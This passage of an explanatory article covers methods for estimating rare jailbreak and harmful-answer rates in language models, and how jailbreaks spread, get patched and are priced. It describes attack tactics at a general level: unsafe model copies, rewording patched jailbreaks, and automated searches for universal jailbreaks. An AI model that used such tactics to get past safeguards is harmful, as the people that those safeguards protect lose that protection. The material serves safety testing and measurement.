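The publisher can also use the line in the other direction, to estimate what share of prompts fail at least half the time. Such prompts have a score of 0.37 or more, which corresponds on the line to about one prompt in 47 million.

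The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the riskiest prompt had failed 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, and the ten scores still lay on a line, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 4.4% instead of 13%.

Noise in the measured probabilities can also make a tail appear where none exists. Suppose all 1,000 prompts fail 0.1% of the time, and the publisher draws 100 answers to each. About 90 prompts will produce one failure, and four or five will produce at least two. The ten riskiest prompts will then appear to fail 1% or 2% of the time, at least ten times the true rate.

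### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts from a log-normal distribution fitted to all the test prompts instead of the ten riskiest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

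The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. Larger tests reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing harmful information. A model's token probabilities give that probability exactly in a single run, without a judge. But a model can word the same information in many other ways, so this probability is lower than the probability of a harmful answer.

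The researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a particular keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The task was easier in one way, because the lowest nonzero probability that can be measured with 100 answers is 1%, which left much less room for large errors. The keyword check would also count a refusal as harmful if it contained the word.

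### When test prompts and real prompts differ

The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the future prompts come from the same source. This was true in the experiments because one model wrote all the prompts on a topic from the same instructions. Real users' prompts are more varied, and attackers can change theirs when a model refuses. The researchers didn't test either situation.

Even when test prompts come from the same source as later prompts, the forecast can fail if the test is too small to include every dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose one in 5,000 prompts to the detective chatbot is in Welsh, and the chatbot gives in to these prompts far more often than to English ones. A random test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no Welsh. The ten riskiest prompts would then all be in English, and the line fitted to them would forecast only the worst English prompt, even though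 about 20 of the next 100,000 prompts would be in Welsh.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts.

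In the earlier experiments, by contrast, about a third of the forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the tail is straight, the usual way of plotting the ten scores makes the forecast slightly too high on average. A tail that bends upward, or a dangerous kind of prompt missing from the test, pushes the forecast down. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from their prompts, since thousands of people wrote the WildChat prompts and one model wrote the others. The studies also measured different behaviors.

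With enough prompts, two sources can provably differ by any amount in their worst prompts even if they are almost identical by standard measures of overall difference. So a developer can't justify a forecast by showing that test prompts resemble real traffic on average.

Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that a line fitted to a small set of prompts correctly predicts its riskiest answers on a larger set. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. They tested the trained models only on the kinds of prompts used in training, so the forecast could still be too low for a new kind.

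A test made mostly of common prompts contains enough information to forecast rare failures if the rare prompts are more extreme versions of the common ones, but not if they are different in kind, like the Welsh prompts. This distinction is therefore important to the long-tail argument.

### Importance sampling over prompts

Testers can see more failures by testing risky prompts more often than users send them, then correct the estimate by giving each one less weight. Suppose requests in verse make up 0.1% of the detective chatbot's traffic, and the publisher makes them half of a 1,000-prompt test. Each verse prompt is 500 times as common in the test as in traffic, so it counts for 1/500 of a prompt. If 90 of the 500 verse prompts jailbreak the chatbot, they add 90/500/1,000, or 0.018%, to the overall failure rate. That equals the 18% failure rate on verse multiplied by its 0.1% share of traffic.

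In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) used this idea, called importance sampling, to estimate the probability that a random input would make a language model choose a particular next token. They tested three tiny models with one to four layers, using tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, and they checked the estimates against about four billion random inputs per model and type of input. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both were more accurate than plain random sampling.

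The correction requires the exact probability of each input. Wu and Hilton knew these probabilities because they defined the inputs themselves, for example as random strings of hexadecimal characters. Nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular paragraph to a chatbot. Importance sampling could in principle measure how much rare prompts add to the failure rate, but only if we knew how rare each prompt is. Developers with traffic logs can estimate the shares of broad kinds of prompt and use those shares for stratified sampling instead.

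The method's search for risky inputs may also produce no failures, in which case the estimate is exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this often happens with the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu propose searching through the model's internal activations instead, where small steps are possible, and compare this with an older activation method that tends to overestimate. Their method was usually more accurate when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method could score better because of its upward bias. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

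### Importance sampling over answers

Angell and colleagues avoided the need to know how common each prompt is by keeping the prompt fixed and estimating how often the model gives a harmful answer to it. Multiplying the probabilities that a model assigns to each token of an answer gives the exact probability of the whole answer. Their method draws answers from an unsafe copy of the model and weights each one by how much more or less likely the original was to write it. With k answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

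p̂ = (1/k) × [w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ], where wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here P(xᵢ) is the probability of the answer under the original model, Q(xᵢ) is its probability under the unsafe copy, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge flags the answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the detective chatbot gives away the ending in one of 10,000 answers to a direct question, and an unsafe copy does so in half of its answers. If every revealing answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, each gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 answers from the copy, about 250 reveal the ending, so the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. If the publisher sampled 500 answers from the original chatbot instead, it would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

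Angell and colleagues made the unsafe copy with activation steering. They compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the average difference to its activity as it wrote. A heavily steered model writes answers that the original almost never would, which makes the weights erratic. To keep the two models close, they could blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or let the copy write only the first part of each answer and the original the rest. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and applied them to all of them.

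The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, it could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the researchers checked its estimates against only 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers per request, and they left out requests for which none of those answers was a failure. The comparison therefore can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as the five-in-a-trillion chance that Phi-4 would help with one request in its original wording.

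The method estimates each prompt's risk separately, so it requires no assumption about which prompts people send unless someone wants a failure rate for a whole service. Angell and colleagues also used estimates from a test set containing a random 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst-prompt risk on the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request probably appeared in both sets. This made the task much easier than predicting the risk of requests that nobody had tested.

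### When the unsafe copy fails differently

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the copy rarely fails in the way the original usually does. Suppose the original chatbot still reveals the ending once in 10,000 answers, and that 80% of those failures are careless plot summaries and 20% name the murderer outright. The unsafe copy names the murderer in almost half its answers but writes a careless summary in only one in 1,000.

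A sample of 500 answers from the copy has a 61% chance of containing no careless summaries. In that case, the publisher would estimate a failure rate of about one in 50,000, a fifth of the true rate. If one careless summary appears, it gets a weight of 0.08, about 2,000 times the weight of an answer that names the murderer, and the estimate rises to nearly twice the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but most are too low.

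Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If μ is the true failure probability, N the number of answers and r the share of the copy's answers that are failures, the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how differently the failures are distributed in the two models. It is zero if the copy makes every kind of failure more likely by the same factor. In the earlier example, D is zero and the typical error with 500 answers is about 4%. With the careless summaries, the copy fails just as often, but D is about 319 and the typical error is 113%, so a more harmful copy isn't necessarily more useful.

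Testers can't reliably detect this problem from the sample. When no careless summary appears in it, all the weights are nearly equal and the estimate looks precise. Yang and colleagues point out that estimates of D from a sample are most misleading when the copy's coverage is worst.

The paper's own method trains the copy's weights to make a failure more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Unlike activation steering, it doesn't need examples of the failure. For some events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. But the events checked most precisely were simple, such as the appearance of particular tokens, and the two models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Harmful answers are much harder to define, and the method may do less well on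 them.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't use an unsafe copy of the model. The original model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at set points. At each pause, the method duplicates unfinished answers that seem to be heading toward a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that their total stays the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average estimates for three categories of harmful request were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues.

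But this comparison is weak evidence about rare failures, because the true probabilities (2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%) were high enough to measure by plain sampling. With the same number of answers, plain sampling would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28% of the true values, roughly as good as the new method or better. In a harder test, a small model that writes children's stories produced a toxic one about once in 80,000 tries. Averaged over 40 runs, estimates from the new method's best versions came within 5% of the true value, but estimates from single runs varied by more than the value itself.

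### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri took Qwen 3 4B and an unsafe copy with the ability to refuse removed, and blended the two models' scores for each next token. They changed the blend in small steps from the unsafe copy to the original. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line, so they measured the rate where failures were common and extended the line to estimate the original model's rate.

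For example, if a blend halfway between the two chatbots reveals the ending in 30% of answers, and a blend three quarters of the way to the original reveals it in 3%, the line predicts 0.3% for the original.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on HarmBench requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. Each method had to identify the requests that the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the test measured how well each method ranked the requests, so a method could score well even if all its probabilities were ten times too high. The importance sampling also drew directly from the version that couldn't refuse, without the adjustments Angell and colleagues had used to keep their copy close to the original.

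The evidence for a straight line comes from one pair of models. If the trend bends before it reaches the original model, the forecast will be wrong. Testers could detect the bend only by sampling the rare failures, which the forecast was meant to avoid.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

A probability of one in 10,000 is hard to measure directly, but it can be the product of four probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea in a method called RARETRAP. If F₁ to Fₘ are increasingly severe events, and each can happen only if the one before it does, the probability of the most severe is

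P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

The researchers used it to estimate how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the steps were as follows:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from the 100 prompts behind those answers, they made small random changes to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that brought the answer below 878 tokens. In the new set, the longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens.
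3. They repeated this from 1,719 tokens, and the next threshold was 8,118.
4. They repeated it once more. In the last set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. It took 3,700 answers. Plain sampling would have produced about one failure in that many. The method requires only sending prompts and reading answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

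Eshra and colleagues tested the method on runaway length and endless repetition, not on jailbreaks. Both behaviors can be measured by degree. An answer of 1,719 tokens is a step toward one of 20,000, and a computer can count tokens without a judge. A refusal often doesn't show how close the model came to complying. If 99% of answers get a harm score of zero, testers can't select the most harmful tenth. They could use each prompt's failure probability as the scale instead, but would then have to estimate it for thousands of prompts, perhaps by importance sampling. Eshra and colleagues also note that tied scores can bias their estimates, which would matter for judges that use only a few grades.

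The paper compares the method's estimates with those from plain sampling in four cases, and the averages over five runs agreed. It makes no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. Many of the other results didn't test the stepwise part of the method, because in 16 of 40 cases on open models at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts had already caused the failure.

### How rare depends on which prompts

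Those high rates come from the prompts. RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers, turns them into 40 points in the space where a small language model represents its tokens, and picks the token nearest to each point, so the 40 tokens need not form a sentence. Phi-4-reasoning wrote at least 20,000 tokens in response to each of the 200 prompts made this way, although Eshra and colleagues describe such long responses as rare with ordinary prompts.

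Changing the small model that supplies the tokens changes which prompts are likely, and this had a large effect on the estimates:

| Model tested | Failure | Source of prompts | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | At least 20,000 tokens | Its own tokens | 54.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | At least 20,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B's tokens | 0.93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Extreme repetition | Qwen3-0.6B's tokens | 5.0% |
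| Qwen3.8-27B | Extreme repetition | Qwen2.5-0.5B's tokens | 0.088% |
| OLMo-3-7B | At least 20,000 tokens | Its own tokens | 0.39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | At least 20,000 tokens | Qwen3-0.6B's tokens | 1.6% |

The first two estimates differ by a factor of 59 for the same model and the same failure. Using a model's own tokens didn't always give the higher estimate, so testers can't correct for the choice of tokens with a fixed multiplier. Some of the variation is sampling error, but the largest gaps are probably too big for sampling error to explain.

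Each of these estimates applies only to its own source of prompts, so none is the model's true failure rate. Eshra and colleagues say that theirs are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". For jailbreaks too, a claim that a model fails once in a million prompts is incomplete without the source of the prompts, which could be ordinary users, attackers or a program. A developer and a critic who use different sources could both be correct in reporting rates that differ a hundredfold.

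A shared artificial source is still useful for comparing models. For example, with prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the chance of a runaway answer was 0.39% for Qwen3-14B and 38.5% for Qwen3.5-9B. Another source could give a different result, so the comparison is most reliable when several sources agree.

### Access, cost and judges' mistakes

The methods suit different testers, mainly because of the access they require:

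| Method | What testers must know about prompts | Access to the model | Amount of testing in the published experiments | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts | Test prompts come from the same source as future ones | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | 100 to 1,000 prompts per forecast | The test lacks a dangerous kind of prompt |
| Importance sampling over prompts | The exact probability of each prompt | Full access to its internals | About 65,000 runs of a tiny model | The search finds no failures |
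| Importance sampling over answers | Nothing, for a single prompt | Full access to its internals | 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt, plus the work of making an unsafe copy | The copy fails in different ways |
| Extrapolating from blended models | Nothing, for a single prompt | Token scores from the model and a less safe version | Up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling | The trend isn't straight |
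| Stepwise sampling (RARETRAP) | A procedure that generates the prompts | Prompts and answers only | 200 to 3,700 answers | The failure has no graded scale, or the prompts are unrealistic |

A developer can combine some of these methods by using importance sampling over answers to estimate the per-prompt probabilities that the forecast needs, which takes much less computation than drawing thousands of answers to each prompt. Outside researchers usually can't do this with a commercial model because they don't have its weights.

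For jailbreaks, these methods generally estimate how often a judge flags an answer. When real failures are rare, the judge's false flags can outnumber them, as in plain sampling. A more efficient method then estimates the flag rate more precisely but doesn't correct for the false flags.

Importance sampling can greatly magnify the effect of a single mistake by the judge. Suppose the original chatbot refuses nine times as often as its unsafe copy, so a typical refusal gets a weight of about 9. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 answers from the copy, that mistake adds 9/500, or 1.8 percentage points, to the estimate. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, the estimate is about 180 times too high.

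A judge that is too lenient creates a different problem, because testers build the unsafe copy to produce the failures that the judge recognizes. Liu and colleagues tested this by widening the definition of a toxic story after sampling and reusing the old samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 3% under the original definition but 58% too low under the widest one, because the copy had rarely written the milder stories that now counted. Most versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2%, because the original model had written all of the answers.

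Testers can catch some of these errors by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights. They shouldn't automatically delete those answers as outliers, because a large weight can come from either a wrongly flagged refusal or a common kind of failure that the unsafe copy almost never produces.

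## How attackers turn rare prompts into common ones

A random sample of traffic weights each prompt by how often people send it, but attackers look for prompts that work, however rare they are. A prompt that almost nobody would think of can do little harm for months, then a great deal in the week after someone posts it online.

### Weighting prompts by what attackers send

To measure how often attacks succeed, we can weight each kind of prompt by its share of attacks, aᵢ, instead of its share of traffic. Attackers drop prompts that don't work and reuse those that do, so aᵢ tends to rise wherever the model's failure rate, pᵢ, is high. When a developer fixes a popular jailbreak, its pᵢ falls and attackers move to other prompts. An estimate of the failure rate on attacks is therefore likely to go out of date faster than one based on ordinary traffic.

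Suppose three readers want the detective chatbot to name the murderer:

- The first asks directly, once. The chatbot gives in to this question once in 1,000 tries.
- The second pastes in a jailbreak from a forum. The publisher has mostly fixed it, but it still works 5% of the time.
- The third writes 300 new prompts. Only one new prompt in 200 has any chance of working, and those work half the time, so each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success.

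The third reader has a 53% chance of getting the ending at least once, by the formula for repeated tries. That is more than ten times the second reader's chance, even though the third reader's prompts succeed only a twentieth as often. Even the attack-weighted rate makes searching look much safer than copying, because every discarded attempt lowers the average. A successful searcher also ends up with a prompt that works half the time and that anyone else can copy.

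### From one in a billion to most failures

Suppose the chatbot receives a billion prompts a month, and ordinary use leads it to reveal an ending 10,000 times. In January, one reader sends a new jailbreak once. In February, the reader posts it on a forum, and people use it 100,000 times. In March, the publisher patches it, but people keep trying it just as often.

| Month | Uses | Success rate | Endings revealed by the jailbreak | Share of all revealed endings |
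|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 50% | 0.5 on average | 0.005% |
| February | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 83% |
| March | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 5% |

Between January and February, the jailbreak's share of traffic rose from one in a billion to one in 10,000. This made the overall failure rate six times as high, although the model was no more likely to fail each time the jailbreak was used. About 20,000 uses were enough to cause as many failures as all other prompts combined.

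In January, a random sample of a million prompts would have had a 0.1% chance of containing the jailbreak, so the long-tail argument is right that a test would almost certainly have missed it. In February, a sample of the same size would have contained about 100 copies, and most of that month's failures came from this one prompt, which people sent 100,000 times. Every copied jailbreak, including the seven in WildChat, began as a prompt that one person sent once. Whether most successful jailbreaks come from rare prompts therefore depends on the date as well as on the rule for grouping prompts.

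### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

The most detailed record of this process is *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which covers 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, including 509 from prompt-sharing websites, 469 from Discord chat servers and 425 from Reddit forums. Most of the jailbreaks came from Discord and Reddit until August 2023, but from September more than 75% came from the websites.

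Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 (79%) did so only once. Another 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. Those 28 were 3.5% of the accounts but shared about 18% of the jailbreaks, if none of theirs overlapped. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups with similar wording. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in each of these small groups over 42 days, compared with 24 accounts over 208 days for each larger group. Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One group that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another not to post the prompts publicly. Anyone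 who monitored only public forums would have missed those prompts for months.

The researchers suggest that jailbreaks spread when they work and otherwise soon disappear. Their tests show that this can only be part of the explanation. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 largest groups succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for prompts from smaller groups. However, 27% of the prompts in the larger groups succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 12% in the smaller groups.

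### What a patch left working

Five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. To see what OpenAI's updates had changed, Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the largest groups and 129 from smaller ones on three versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version (2023) | Questions without a jailbreak | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, average | Small groups, best prompt |
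|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June update made almost no difference, while the November update stopped most of the jailbreaks. The success rate without a jailbreak is high because the test included questions about law, finance and political campaigning, which the model often answered. In March, it answered only 5% of plain questions about illegal activity.

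By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than the same question asked directly. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the prompt included one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected the jailbreaks themselves. Such a safeguard can block a popular jailbreak without making the model better at refusing the request that comes with it.

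The update also reversed which group of jailbreaks worked more often. In March, the less popular jailbreaks worked slightly less often than the popular ones, so they would have needed about 52% of all uses to cause most of the failures. In November, they worked about 1.6 times as often as the popular ones, which lowered the threshold to 39%. Three prompts from the smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time. "Less popular" means that a prompt had few variants online, not that few people used it, and the averages come from small samples. Still, this is some of the best evidence for the long-tail argument, because it shows that patching well-known jailbreaks can leave less common ones as the bigger risk.

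Small changes in wording also made many of the blocked prompts work again. The average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the kind of change, and fewer than ten attempts were usually enough to beat the original. If the researchers reported the first version that did better, some improvement was guaranteed, though not one this large. Each altered prompt counts as a new and rare jailbreak by its exact wording, but it uses the same common tactic that OpenAI had tried to stop.

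### Reuse and patching since 2025

Old jailbreaks can still work on new models. 0DIN, a company that sells AI security services, says that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours of the model's release on June 9, 2026. We can't calculate a success rate from this count without the number of attempts, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in the result.

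Another Fable 5 jailbreak led to the best-documented patch of a recent model. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government restricted access to the model, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, to block the behavior Amazon had reported. On June 30, it announced that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

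So the fix took at most 18 days, which is probably not typical because the model was offline and the government was involved. Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

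Developers also check whether old jailbreaks still work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and against new automated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gain may be because the attacks were designed for older models.

There are no public statistics on how long patches usually take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call for publishing developers' fix times for each model. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported to xAI a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports, but their programs for weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to keep their findings secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave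 warn that this may stop a researcher from telling a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its models. The jailbreak could then keep working there after the first company patches it.

When a model's weights are public, its developer can't patch the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse.

### How much work a new jailbreak takes

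Copying a known jailbreak can be much faster than searching for a new one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, and tested it on requests related to biological weapons. For the first system, they found and applied a publicly known weakness in 10 minutes. For the second, they needed more than seven hours to develop a new jailbreak.

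The institute measured seven hours of expert work to find the jailbreak, which is a real obstacle for a novice. But someone who copies the finished prompt may need only minutes. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore helps a developer most if it can also patch them before they spread.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. In May 2026, its red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026). Effort also varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a red-teamer describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have focused much of their protective effort on a few dangerous subjects, so an average over all harmful requests can hide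 both the strongest and the weakest protection.

Some defenses have held for much longer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, although it also refused many harmless requests. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38% and was about as robust, but its robustness was measured on synthetic tests.

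*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated attack prompts against four models. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked in every subject tested, and finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

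These estimates apply to one set of tools. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold. Many of the building blocks came from public forums and code collections, so a successful prompt could be a new combination of entirely familiar parts.

Some models are harder to jailbreak than others, which also affects which ones people attack. Someone refused by one model can try another, so a developer that makes its own model safer may push some attacks toward less safe ones. That model's failure rate would then fall by a larger proportion than the total number of successful attacks across all models.

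### What searching finds and misses

Tests with fixed sets of attacks have understated how often adaptive attackers succeed. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that fixed disguises almost never worked and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

Testers can search for failures as attackers do, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* points out that they may find failures too rare to come up in practice. They may also miss real ones by searching in the wrong place or stopping before they find the most effective prompt.

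The first objection is strong for ordinary users, who will never type most of the strange texts that an automated search produces, but weaker for attackers, who can run their own searches. A tester can ask whether an attacker with realistic access and budget could find the same prompt. An attacker on a commercial chatbot probably couldn't repeat a search that needed access to the model's internal workings. But if the search needed only a normal account and a few hundred dollars, the prompt's rarity in traffic offers little protection.

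GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example of the second problem. FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak for it. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. The two findings may use different definitions of "universal", but FAR.AI had warned that its result covered only the attacks it ran.

Forecasting from a random sample avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Testers need a random sample to cover ordinary users and a search to cover determined attackers, and they should report the two results separately.

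### When one success is enough

The overall failure rate is the right measure for harms that add up one answer at a time. If a chatbot insults people or encourages self-harm, each bad answer mostly affects one person, so halving the rate roughly halves the harm. Failures on common prompts are especially important because they reach people who weren't trying to get a bad answer. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak to get a rude answer is unlikely to be hurt by it.

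One jailbreak that gets help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people can outweigh millions of refusals. The same can be true in cybersecurity. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Anthropic can raise the rating of even a narrow or unreliable jailbreak if a single answer is dangerous enough, such as one revealing a new critical flaw in widely used software.

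A jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing new. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak's rating can also rise without any change in the model. If a jailbreak takes months of specialist work to find, it gets no points for ease of access, but it gets full points on that measure once it is public.

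Success rates can still matter for the most serious harms, because an attack may require many answers. If an attacker needs 20 answers, a jailbreak that works 90% of the time takes about 22 prompts on average, while one that works 1% of the time takes about 2,000. The extra prompts give the developer far more chances to notice the attempts and close the account.
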